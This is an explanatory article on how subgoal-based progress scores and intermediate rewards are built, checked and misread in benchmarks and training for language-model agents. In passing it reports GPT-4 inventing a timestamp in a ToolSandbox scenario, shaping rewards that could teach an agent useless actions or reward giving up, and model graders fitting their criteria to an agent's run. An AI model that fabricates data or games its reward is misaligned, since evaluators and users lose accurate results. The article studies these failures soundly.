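# Subgoals and intermediate rewards in agent evaluation: when progress scores mislead

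## What is a progress score, and why do evaluators use one?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions in an environment over many steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, and the environment can be a web browser, a computer terminal, a robot's workbench or a simulated kitchen. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring each attempt. Under the simplest rule, an attempt passes if the agent completes the whole task and fails otherwise. The agent's success rate is the share of attempts that pass.

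Many benchmark designers also give partial credit. They define subgoals (also called milestones, checkpoints or subtasks), which are intermediate conditions that earn credit when met, and combine them into a progress score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that measures how far an attempt got. The practice is older than language-model agents. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, reported both a model's rate of full success and the share of "goal-conditions" it had met at the end of an attempt. A model that sliced a potato and moved a slice to the counter without heating it scored 2/4 on goal-conditions and 0 on full success.

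### One task, scored step by step

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that made progress scores a standard part of testing language-model agents, uses a similar kitchen task as a running example. The goal is to put a clean egg in the microwave. The agent types short commands into a text simulation of a household and reads a description of what happened. Ma and colleagues list four subgoals, each worth 0.25: open the fridge, take an egg from it, clean the egg at the sink, and put the egg in the microwave. The table shows two made-up runs, one in which the agent finishes the task and one in which it cleans the egg, leaves it on the countertop and stops.

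| Step | Run that finishes | Score | Run that stops early | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the fridge | 0.00 | Go to the fridge | 0.00 |
| 2 | Open the fridge | 0.25 | Open the fridge | 0.25 |
| 3 | Take the egg | 0.50 | Take the egg | 0.50 |
| 4 | Go to the sink | 0.50 | Go to the sink | 0.50 |
| 5 | Clean the egg | 0.75 | Clean the egg | 0.75 |
| 6 | Go to the microwave | 0.75 | Go to the countertop | 0.75 |
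| 7 | Open the microwave | 0.75 | Put the egg on the countertop | 0.75 |
| 8 | Put the egg in the microwave | 1.00 | Stop | 0.75 |

A run's trajectory is the full record of its states, observations and actions, in order. Both runs have a success score of 0 through step 7, and only the first run's last action changes either score. The progress score changes earlier, in jumps. Walking to the sink is necessary, but it doesn't raise the progress score because no subgoal covers it.

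The action that earns the first 0.25 depends on how someone wrote the list of subgoals. In their slides on the benchmark, Ma and colleagues score a related task, putting a clean bowl in the fridge, at 0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 over five actions. The agent gets its first 0.25 for walking to the countertop where the bowl stands, because the first subgoal is to find the bowl. In the egg task, the agent earns nothing for walking to the fridge and gets its first 0.25 when it opens the door.

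### Two formulas

Most progress scores are weighted averages. Let $r_k$ be the score on subgoal $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ the weight of that subgoal. For $K$ subgoals the progress score is

$$P=\frac{w_1 r_1+w_2 r_2+\dots+w_K r_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}.$$

With equal weights and yes-or-no subgoals, $P$ is the share of subgoals met, as in the egg task. Unequal weights let a designer mark some parts of the work as more important. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of repairing a program that sends far too many queries to its database. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the queries earns 0.35, keeping the data intact earns 0.20, and passing the supplied tests earns 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries, but damages the data and fails the tests, scores 0.60, compared with 0.50 under equal weights.

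Designers compute the average at different times and under different conditions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, checks the final state of the machine against about 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, so that an agent can take any valid route. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, adds prerequisites, so if an item fails, every item that depends on it also counts as failed.

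AgentBoard has a second kind of formula. Ma and colleagues compute the average after every step and keep the highest value so far, which they call the progress rate:

$$r_t=\max(P_0,P_1,\dots,P_t),\qquad P_i=\frac{f(s_i,g_1)+\dots+f(s_i,g_K)}{K}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the average after step $i$, $s_i$ is the state after that step, $g_k$ is the $k$-th subgoal, and $f$ is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. For the egg run to reach 1.00, a subgoal must still count after the agent has met it, since an egg in the microwave is no longer in the agent's hand. The scores on the bowl slide do add up this way. When a half-finished state can be compared directly with the finished one, a single matching score replaces the average $P_i$. For a spreadsheet task, this score is the proportion of cells that match the correct sheet.

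AgentBoard's progress rate is a running maximum, so it can never fall. Suppose a puzzle has two conditions, block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. An agent puts block 2 on block 3, takes it off again and gives up. Its progress rate is 0.5, while a check of the final state gives 0. A 0.5 in AgentBoard therefore means that the agent was halfway through its list at some point, but it may not have ended there. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) instead uses an equal-weight average of the subgoals that hold after each step, so the score drops when an agent leaves a correct state or overwrites a valid entry.

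### Measuring an agent and training one

The same subgoals can also be used to train an agent, and evaluation and training share enough vocabulary to cause confusion. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is, and the return as the total reward the agent collects. Many methods discount later rewards, so they count for less.

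An agent receives a sparse reward only at the end of a task. In the kitchen task, it receives 1 when the clean egg is in the microwave and nothing before then, so the two runs in the table have returns of 1 and 0. An agent receives a dense reward at many steps. If the reward is 0.25 for each subgoal, the undiscounted returns are 1.00 and 0.75, the same as the two progress scores.

Trainers also have a reason to want the dense version. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Tev* for a common method in which a model makes several attempts at one task and learns from the differences between them. If every attempt fails, there are no differences and the model learns nothing from the task. With a 5% chance of success per attempt and groups of eight, that happens in $0.95^8$, or 66%, of groups; with a 1% chance, it happens in 92%. Hu and colleagues therefore add a shaping reward, which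 is given for progress and is not part of the task's own objective. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) likewise turns events in the simulated household, such as picking up or heating an object, into training signals. AgentBoard uses much the same events for measurement.

A progress score can be used in evaluation without being used in training, and vice versa. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), the agents learn only from the yes-or-no result, and the graded score appears only in the reported results. Mistakes in the score also have different effects in the two uses. If opening the fridge is a poor sign of progress, an evaluator who gives credit for it misjudges the agent without changing it, while a trainer who does so may teach the agent to open fridges whether or not that helps with the task.

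### The case for partial credit

Evaluators use progress scores mainly because success rates provide little information when almost every attempt fails. Khanal and colleagues give the example of a two-hour task with ten subtasks. An agent that completes eight is meaningfully better than one that completes a single subtask, they argue, yet both count as failures. *OSWorld 2.0* makes the same criticism of pass-or-fail scoring on long workflows, where an agent that misses a final check gets the same score as one that never started. The best configuration in that June 2026 evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

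Success rates can fail to distinguish weak agents simply by chance. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 tasks, one with a 1% chance of success on each task and the other with 2%. The chance that neither agent completes any task is $0.99^{50}\times 0.98^{50}$, or about 22%, and in that case their success rates don't show which is better.

The best-known real example comes from AgentBoard. In 2024 Ma and colleagues used it to compare language models, many of them small by today's standards, in nine environments that included household tasks, text adventures, web shopping and database queries. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had average success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, and progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. Ma and colleagues called the success rates similarly negligible and took the wider gap in progress as a sign that Mistral-7b was generally the better agent.

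The progress rate did separate the two models where the success rate could not, but by less than the overall numbers suggest. In four of the nine environments, both models had a success rate of zero. Mistral-7b had the higher progress rate in three of these (9.8% against 7.8% on the household tasks, 11.0% against 3.2% in the text adventures, 4.7% against 4.1% in planning puzzles) and trailed by 27.2% to 29.3% in the fourth, where agents edit to-do lists and spreadsheets. Its average lead across the four was about two points. About 60% of the total gap came from two other environments, simulated science experiments and database queries, where Mistral-7b also had a few successes and Llama2-13b had none. When Ma and colleagues reran the models, the overall progress rates were 22.6% ± 0.2 for Mistral-7b and 19.1% ± 1.9 for Llama2-13b, a smaller gap but still a clear one. Mistral-7b also had the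 higher success rate in both runs.

Ties of this kind still occur with better models, but where they occur has changed. Ten of the seventeen models that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* fully completed none of its tasks, though their average partial credit still differed. On the enlarged *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra fully completed 42.9% of the tasks.

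Success rates can also hide improvement within a single system. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of benchmarks for robots and other physical systems, describes an agent that kept experience from earlier attempts at inserting a tube. Its score rose from 4 to 36, but its success rate on that task in the development set stayed at zero. A team that watched only the success rate would have had no reason to think that keeping the experience had any effect. The review also cites a result by Snyder and colleagues that progress scores can distinguish two robot control policies in fewer trials than success-or-failure results can. Needing fewer trials matters a good deal when each one requires a machine and perhaps a person to reset the scene.

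Finally, progress scores help evaluators diagnose failures. A curve of progress over steps narrows down where an attempt went wrong, which a success rate can't do. In AgentBoard, most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) stopped making progress after about six steps, while GPT-4 kept making progress over 30 steps in the household tasks and planning puzzles. Comparing progress with success can also help. In the two tool-using environments, CodeLlama-34b had higher progress rates than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0% and 48.8% against 52.5% and 41.8%) but lower success rates (13.3% and 7.5% against 25.0% and 12.5%). Ma and colleagues traced this reversal to the larger model often failing to issue the "finish" command.

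They took this as a point in favour of the progress rate, which such habits affect less. But someone who wants a question answered may well prefer the model that submits its answer, and by that standard the success rate ranked the two models correctly. The progress rate helped reveal a fixable fault in one model, but it also ranked that model first.

Careful designers therefore report both figures. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, reports the success rate together with a task score from 0 to 100, on which an attempt scores 100 if and only if it succeeds. Its stated reason is that a success rate omits how far a failed attempt got, while a progress score on its own can reward work that never completes the task. This scale defines what a score of 100 means but not what lower scores mean, and evaluators rely on those lower scores when nearly every attempt fails.

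A higher progress score may not mean that an agent is closer to finishing. In the egg task, the agent that walked away from a clean egg on the countertop has a score of 0.75. The agent in the successful run has the same score at step 6, when it is standing in front of the microwave with the egg in its hand. Both have one subgoal left, but the first agent has already stopped and the second is two actions from the end. An agent at 0.25 that is still working may be more likely to finish than the one that stopped.

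## How are subgoals and intermediate rewards produced?

Producing subgoals requires deciding which steps count as progress, such as opening the fridge but not walking to it. In some benchmarks, a person plays through the task and takes notes. In others, a programmer writes checks on the environment, or people correct a list drafted by a language model. Designers of training rewards often use a model alone to pick milestones from successful runs or grade every step. All of these methods rely on assumptions about how agents complete tasks, and a score of 0.5 means little to a reader who doesn't know them.

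### Annotation by hand

For AgentBoard's science experiments, grid-world puzzles and text adventures, a graduate student played each task and recorded the observations that an agent needs on the way to the goal. Ma and colleagues stored these observations as text patterns. In the household tasks, for instance, the environment answers each command with a sentence, and one pattern matches the sentence reporting that the agent has picked up any of the numbered pencils. A household task with $N$ subgoals has $N-1$ of these patterns, and the environment's success signal serves as the last subgoal. Once the patterns exist, a program can score any number of runs with almost no further effort.

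Three rounds of checks followed. Each annotator first rechecked their own tasks. Two annotators per environment then inspected a sample of 5 to 10 items, and finally someone who knew all the environments reviewed another sample. The inspectors played the tasks themselves and saw the score after every step. If a score looked unreasonable, more annotators discussed whether to change the subgoal. When they found an error, they also corrected other tasks with the same error.

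Where AgentBoard uses a matching score instead of annotated subgoals, whoever writes the formula decides what counts as progress. In web shopping, the score averages three product scores: one for the best match in the search results, one for the best available version of the product the agent opens, and one for the product it orders. An agent can therefore earn credit when a suitable product appears in its search results, even if it never chooses that product.

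Text patterns work only if every successful attempt produces the same observations, so Ma and colleagues required a single set of subgoals for each task. Agents can still take different routes. An agent that has to go to a red ball can walk straight to it or visit a grey box first, and either way it finds the ball and then reaches it. But in ScienceWorld, the simulation of science experiments, an agent can vaporise a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace. If the list of subgoals mentions the stove, an agent that uses the furnace gets too little credit, and if there are two lists, the same state can have two scores. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting the task to specify the stove.

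They say they adapted fewer than 5% of the problems in this way, which is correct for the benchmark as a whole (40 of 1,013). However, 36 of those 40 are among ScienceWorld's 90 tasks, so the assumption was false for two-fifths of the tasks in that environment until they changed them to fit it.

The changes appear to affect difficulty, although Ma and colleagues write that they don't. In their own example, the original task is to freeze orange juice. The rewritten version tells the agent to do it in the kitchen and lists the pot, freezer, thermometer and fridge it can use. Without that information, the agent would have had eight rooms to explore. The five new subgoals include opening the freezer and opening the fridge, so an agent that froze the juice without opening the fridge would miss one.

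The database-query tasks fit the assumption better because Ma and colleagues designed the tools around it. No tool can be replaced by a combination of others, so each question requires a fixed set of calls, and the output of each call becomes a subgoal. An agent that knows the answer and skips the database doesn't pass.

Ma and colleagues also wrote new goals for the text adventures, because the original games take 50 to 300 steps, which was too long for the models of the time. An agent can reach each new goal within 15 subgoals. In one game, the original goal is to enter a dungeon and find a bar, and the new goal is to find the way into a secret passage, which takes 8 steps. The count of 40 adapted problems excludes these games because it covers only changes made to get a single set of subgoals.

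### Checks on the environment's state

Text patterns suit environments that describe every event in a sentence. On a company network or a desktop computer, evaluators more often write programs that inspect the files, databases and websites the agent has worked on. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with a code repository, file storage, a project tracker and a chat system where a language model plays the agent's colleagues. Its designers wrote checkpoints in English for 175 tasks, gave each checkpoint points according to its importance to the task, and then turned the checkpoints into programs, mostly short Python functions. In one software task, these functions check that the agent has copied a code repository, built the program and started a server.

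A check on the final state gives no credit for work that doesn't change that state. An agent that has read every document it needs for a report but hasn't started writing may have changed nothing on the network. Some checks in TheAgentCompany are therefore based on the trajectory instead, such as which pages the agent visited or whether it asked the right colleague a question.

When a simple function can't grade the work, as with a written report, Xu and colleagues prompt a language model to grade it against a rubric or a reference answer. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both as the grader and to play the simulated coworkers. *OSWorld 2.0* limits model grading more strictly. Models answer yes-or-no checklists, and their grades account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. Its designers accepted a grading prompt only after it consistently gave accurate grades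 to both correct final states and wrong ones that were easy to mistake for correct.

TheAgentCompany's partial score also contains a large bonus for finishing:

$$S_{\text{partial}}=0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}},$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent with 8 of 10 points scores 0.40, and the last two points take it to 1.00. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Working backwards through the formula, it earned about 48% of the available points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it failed. Other benchmarks report the plain share of points, so their partial scores are not comparable with 39.3% until someone removes the bonus.

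*ToolSandbox* (2024), by Lu, Holleis and colleagues at Apple, adds rules about order and a list of things the agent must not do. Its agents use tools such as messaging, reminders and maps while they talk to a simulated user. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

1. The cellular service setting changes to on.
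2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls the message tool with the correct arguments, after both earlier milestones.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after the third milestone.

The first two milestones can happen in either order. Each milestone has a similarity measure from 0 to 1, which a program applies to every turn of the conversation. The program then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average similarity while keeping the required order. An agent loses no credit if it tries to send the message too early, gets a connection error, turns the service on and tries again, because the second attempt counts for the third milestone.

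The same matching procedure checks the trajectory for forbidden events, which Lu and colleagues call minefields. If the trajectory matches a minefield at all, it scores 0, however many milestones it has met. Most minefields are in scenarios that the agent can't complete because the designers have withheld a tool. In one of these, GPT-4 had no way to get the current time, so it made up a timestamp, passed it to a tool that computes time differences, and scored 0.

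One expert wrote the 1,032 scenarios, and another played the agent to test the milestones and minefields. They had to foresee both the events that every good solution contains (milestones) and the mistakes that should cancel all credit (minefields). An agent that got the phone number without searching the contacts would miss the second milestone even if it sent the right message to the right person.

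Researchers sometimes convert these graded scores back into passes and failures. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier protocol and counts a ToolSandbox scenario as a success when its score exceeds 0.55. The agent that found the phone number another way would pass, since it scores about 0.75. But turning on the service and finding the contact are together worth 0.50 in the same scenario, so an agent that sends a poor message could also pass if the message partly matches the last two milestones.

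Writing a program for every milestone takes work, and the programs need access to the environment. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), Chong, Abichandani and colleagues replace the programs with notes in plain language, such as a note that the agent should enable the Wi-Fi. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade an attempt, reads the log and decides whether the agent did what each note describes. Chong and colleagues run the judge several times and take the majority answer. The same procedure works for ToolSandbox and for quite different benchmarks, but the judge can grade only what the log records. The paper's measures of how quickly an agent progresses also assume that it can't undo a completed milestone, although in the text-message scenario the agent can do so by switching the cellular service off again.

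### Subgoals that a model drafts and people correct

In 2024 Ma and colleagues considered having language models write AgentBoard's subgoals but decided against it because the models were too weak at the tasks to produce accurate lists. By September 2026 models had improved enough for Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to have DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the first draft of the subgoals for *OSWorld-Pro*. This benchmark covers long tasks on Linux desktops, such as building a spreadsheet, a report and a slide presentation from the same figures. They prompt the model to split a goal into subgoals that each have one objective, need one application and are either met or not met.

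Human annotators then take over. They skip any task whose goal doesn't get the top mark of 5 for clarity and safety. They correct the draft until every subgoal serves the goal, none overlap and together they cover the whole goal. After that they go through a run that a model has already produced and label each step in a fixed order:

- **Targeted:** which subgoal, if any, is the agent working on?
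- **Feasible:** can an agent complete that subgoal in this environment?
- **Progressed:** did the step visibly move the subgoal forward?
- **Completed:** did the step finish the subgoal for the first time?

Suppose the agent has to add a slide to the end of a presentation, give it a title and save the file under a new name. When it clicks the button for a new slide, the annotator marks the slide subgoal as targeted and feasible. If the click creates the slide in the right place, the step also counts as progress and as completion. If the agent then looks at the slide again to confirm it is there, that step usually counts as neither. When a subgoal is infeasible, for example because the menu option it needs doesn't exist, the annotator has to answer no for both progress and completion.

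A reviewer labels the same run without seeing the annotator's work. The two then compare results, and if they disagree on more than 5% of the steps, the task goes back for rework. Neither may use a language model.

The finished set has 305 tasks with one run each, 2,814 subgoals and 67,264 labels, or four labels on each of about 16,800 steps. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 18 minutes per step.

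This effort produced much more detail than a list of subgoals provides. Only 10.6% of the steps completed a subgoal, while 59.8% made progress on one. A score that counts completed subgoals therefore changes at about one step in ten, but the step labels also show whether the steps in between made progress.

When a new agent takes the test, an LLM judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, labels its run instead of a person. The judge reads all of the screenshots and actions in a single request and gives the same four labels. Wang and colleagues put the cost of judging the full set at about $250. The judge's labels are close to the human labels on which subgoals an agent completed, but much less reliable on which steps made progress.

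Wang and colleagues assume that a task's subgoals form a chain, in which an agent has to finish each one before it can start the next. Annotators reordered or edited subgoal lists that broke this rule, and dropped tasks that editing couldn't fix. The rule was meant to exclude easy bundles of unrelated chores, such as opening a video and then a text document, but plenty of ordinary work also has parts that can be done in any order. Chong and colleagues give the example of booking a trip, where the agent can reserve either the flight or the hotel first.

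Even in the tasks that remain, the subgoals also depend on each other less strictly than the rule suggests. In one published example, the agent adds an agenda slide, then a slide with a chart, then a slide of recommendations, but it could write the recommendations before the agenda. The guidelines let a step target only the previous step's subgoal or the one directly after it, so the labels can't properly record the useful work of an agent that skips ahead.

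### Milestones taken from successful runs

The lists described so far stay fixed however the agent behaves, but ADMIRE, the method Zheng, Mo and colleagues present in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), changes its list as the agent learns. ADMIRE produces rewards for training agents that operate a phone by tapping, scrolling and typing.

ADMIRE needs a task that the agent has completed at least once. GPT-4o reads the successful run, with its screenshots, and reduces it to a short list of essential steps, or milestones, such as finding an entry on a page or typing the name of a note. It replaces specific names and dates with placeholders so that the list also fits other versions of the task. After each later success, GPT-4o compares the new run with the list and revises it only if the run shows a shorter or clearer way to do the task. For example, if the agent discovers the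 search bar, it no longer earns rewards for scrolling.

A smaller language model checks whether a step reaches a milestone by converting the milestone and a description of the agent's action into vectors and measuring how similar they are. A similarity above 0.75 counts as a match. The program compares each action only with the next milestone on the list, so the agent can't get credit for milestones out of order. Because the model compares only the two sentences, an action with the right description can match even if it had no effect on the phone.

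In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward, which is equal to the similarity. In a failed run, every step earns

$$R_t=\frac{k}{K}+0.5\,s_t,$$

where $k$ of the $K$ milestones have been reached and $s_t$ is the similarity if step $t$ reaches one and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that reaches the second of four milestones with a similarity of 0.8 earns $0.5+0.4=0.9$ for that step. Zheng and colleagues multiply this by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per training epoch (a round of practice and updating), and they add it to the reward for the final result.

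Human experts rated the final milestones on a five-point scale for whether the described screen elements exist, the order makes sense and the level of detail is suitable. The average was 4.42, and 87.7% of the milestones received a 4 or a 5. Zheng and colleagues don't state how many experts took part or how many milestones they rated. The ratings measure whether a list describes the task sensibly, not whether an agent that has met half of the list is halfway to finishing.

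Zheng and colleagues had human annotators write milestones from the same instructions as GPT-4o, then trained agents on these fixed lists. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the larger of their two agents reached a success rate of 41.4% with the human lists and 44.0% with ADMIRE. On a second benchmark it did better with the human lists, 63.0% against 61.1%, so its average scores were almost equal. The smaller agent did better with ADMIRE on both benchmarks. The generated milestones are therefore about as useful for training as human ones, and much cheaper.

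ADMIRE produces no milestones for a task that the agent has never solved. It had milestones for 83.8% of the training tasks after 100 epochs and for 92.7% by the end. The missing milestones limit its use in evaluation, since evaluators most want partial credit on tasks that no agent completes. They could use milestones from a stronger agent, and Zheng and colleagues had some success training their smaller agent on a list from the larger one, but there may be no stronger agent to supply milestones for the hardest tasks.

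### Scores for every step

Trainers can use a process reward model to tell which steps between milestones are useful. The model learns from labelled steps, then scores each step of new runs. The labels can come from people, an LLM judge or repeated attempts to finish the task.

Human labels look much like those in OSWorld-Pro, and Wang and colleagues mention training rewards as a possible later use of their data. They were partly inspired by PRM-800k, which breaks solutions to mathematics problems into separate steps. Labeling computer work takes 5 to 20 hours per task, so few teams will do it on the scale that training needs.

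An LLM judge is faster. Zheng and colleagues used one as a baseline for ADMIRE. GPT-4o saw the goal, the agent's action and the screenshots before and after it, and answered yes or no to whether the step helped. It was told to answer no when in doubt, but yes whenever the agent ended the attempt, which, taken literally, rewards an agent for giving up. The judge's answers went directly into the agent's reward, and the repeated queries made training take 133% longer than rewarding the final result alone, compared with 13% longer for ADMIRE. A process reward model avoids most of these queries by learning from one batch of labels.

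A judge can also compare several possible next steps from the same point. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, do this for mathematical reasoning rather than for agents. Where a model is unusually uncertain how to continue a solution, they have it write 32 candidate next steps, and a judge labels each one as making meaningful progress or not. They keep only the points where the judge found both kinds. They use the labels to steer a model's internal activity rather than to train a process reward model, though one could be trained on labels like these. Like ADMIRE's baseline, the procedure depends on the judge being able to recognise progress without knowing how the attempt will end.

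Repeated rollouts replace the judge's opinion with an experiment. The trainer stops a run in some state $s$, lets a model continue from there several times and counts how often it completes the task:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac{\text{successful continuations from } s}{\text{all continuations from } s}.$$

A step's effect is the value after it minus the value before it. Nobody has to write a list of subgoals, and a harmful step gets a negative number.

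In a made-up example based on the egg task from the previous section, the agent has taken the egg from the fridge and its next step is to walk to the sink. The score from AgentBoard's list is 0.50 both before and after this step. Suppose two models each continue ten times from both states. The stronger model nearly always cleans the egg. The weaker one often carries it straight to the microwave, unless the model starts at the sink.

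| State | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Egg in hand, at the fridge | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Egg in hand, at the sink | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Value of walking to the sink | 0.0 | +0.4 |

The walk to the sink has no value for the stronger model, which would have gone there anyway, but it is a major step forward for the weaker one. Both labels are correct, but each depends on the model as well as the step. A process reward model trained on the weaker model's rollouts would overrate the walk when scoring a stronger agent, and its labels would go out of date as the agent in training improved.

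Rollouts also distinguish between the two egg runs that both score 0.75 on AgentBoard's list. Almost any model would finish the task if it continued from in front of the microwave, so that run gets a high value, while the run that has already stopped gets 0.

The labels are noisy and take many runs to produce. Ten continuations from each state of an eight-step run require about 80 further runs. Each time, the trainer has to restore the environment to the middle of a task, which is easy in a text simulation but difficult on a live website or a robot's workbench. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of about 0.16, too large to reliably detect small differences between steps. On hard tasks the method has the same problem as the success rate, because when nearly every continuation fails, good and bad steps alike get a value of 0.

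The table compares what the methods cost, how often their scores can change during a run and what each one assumes.

| Method | Cost | Density | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand annotation, as in AgentBoard | People play the tasks and recheck the subgoals; scoring is then almost free | 3 to 6 subgoals or conditions per task on average, depending on the environment | Every successful attempt meets the same subgoals |
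| State checks, as in TheAgentCompany and ToolSandbox | A program or matching rule for each checkpoint, and access to the environment | One change per checkpoint; about 27 checkpoints per task in *OSWorld 2.0* | Designers can foresee the traces that progress leaves |
| Model draft with human correction, as in OSWorld-Pro | 5 to 20 hours of labelling per task; about $250 to judge a new agent on the full set | A completed subgoal at about one step in ten, and labels on every step | Agents complete the subgoals in one order |
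| Milestones from successful runs, as in ADMIRE | 13% more training time than rewarding the result alone | Each milestone, and every step of a failed run | The agent has solved the task before, and its solution is a good guide |
| Step labels from an LLM judge | 133% more training time when the judge grades every step during training | Every step | The judge can recognise progress before the outcome is known |
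| Step labels from rollouts | Several further runs for every labelled step | Every step | The model that continues the run is similar to the agent that gets the score |

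## How accurate are the labels, and how do their errors build up?

A subgoal label can be wrong because someone chose a bad subgoal, or because the person, program or model checking the run misread what the agent did. Benchmark designers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly on small samples. The error rates range from negligible to large enough to reverse a ranking. These errors matter especially for progress scores because a single run can need dozens of labels.

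### Faults in the subgoal lists

Ma and colleagues report that in the second of AgentBoard's three checks, annotators found faults in 25% of the sampled text adventures from Jericho and 10% of the sampled household tasks from AlfWorld. The rates were 5% for the planning puzzles and 4.2% for the grid world. The annotators found no faults in the other five environments.

The samples had only 5 to 10 items per sub-task. AgentBoard has only 20 text adventures, so 25% means at most five faulty games. A rate of zero is also weak evidence, because if a tenth of an environment's lists had faults, a sample of ten would miss them all about 35% of the time. The percentages describe the lists before Ma and colleagues repaired them.

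A faulty subgoal list affects every attempt at its task. If one of the 20 adventures scores every agent 0.20 too high, the average for that environment is 0.01 too high, however often the test is repeated. An error that raises all agents' scores equally doesn't affect comparisons between them, but other errors, such as a needless fridge subgoal, lower scores only on certain routes.

Language models also make errors when they write the list of criteria for a task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a grader that writes a list of criteria for each web task and then scores runs against it. Model-written lists often contained "phantom criteria", the paper's term for requirements that the task never mentioned. If a list has four real requirements and one invented one, an agent that finishes the whole task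 can score 0.80. When a model wrote the list and scored the run in a single request, it also tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done, so the final version of the grader writes the list before it reads the run.

### How often people and judges agree

Even with a sound list, two people can look at the same step and disagree about whether it met a subgoal. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

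$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which both people give the same label, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.940 between the annotator and the independent reviewer on whether a step completed a subgoal, and 0.869 on whether it made progress. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high for completion labels because only 10.6% of steps complete a subgoal. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 81% of the time. The two kappas correspond to agreement on about 98.9% of steps for completion and 93.7% for progress. The 1.1% of steps with disputed completion labels still amount to about one for every nine completions.

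Wang and colleagues compare their LLM judges with people using a different measure, macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of a judge's "yes" labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true "yes" cases it finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common label. The table shows the scores for the best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol with maximum reasoning.

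| Label on each step | Kappa between two people | Macro-F1, person | Macro-F1, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the agent targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step made progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising completion but much worse at recognising progress. Its progress score of 74.7 is also generous, because Wang and colleagues count a progress label only where the judge has already identified the right subgoal and its feasibility. The judge called too few cases infeasible (5.1%, compared with 15.3% for people), and the gap was wider with maximum reasoning than with none.

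Some disagreements about progress have no right answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug in the same step. Judges could reasonably differ on whether to count the feature as progress, given the bug.

For a score based on completed subgoals, these errors are modest. The judge correctly labels the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for an independent reviewer. Its score for a single task is off by 7.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.0 for the reviewer. A score based on whether each step made progress would depend on much less accurate labels.

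Annotators don't always agree as well as they do in OSWorld-Pro. Rosset and colleagues had at least two annotators grade each of 106 web runs. Kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and only 0.36 to 0.45 for how well it carried out the task. Agreement was probably lower than in OSWorld-Pro because these annotators scored a whole run from 0 to 1, while OSWorld-Pro's annotators judge one small condition at a time. Rosset and colleagues then counted scores of 0.8 or above as passes.

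The web annotators also missed failures. When they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgements about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. According to Rosset and colleagues, the verifier had detected failures that the annotators overlooked, though some annotators may simply have deferred to it.

### Wrong verdicts on the whole task

Evaluators often check a progress score against the final result, but that result is also a label that a person or program assigns. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* measured how often an automatic checker fails a run that deserves to pass. GPT-5.5 attempted 165 web tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on the procedure. People then reviewed every run the checker had failed.

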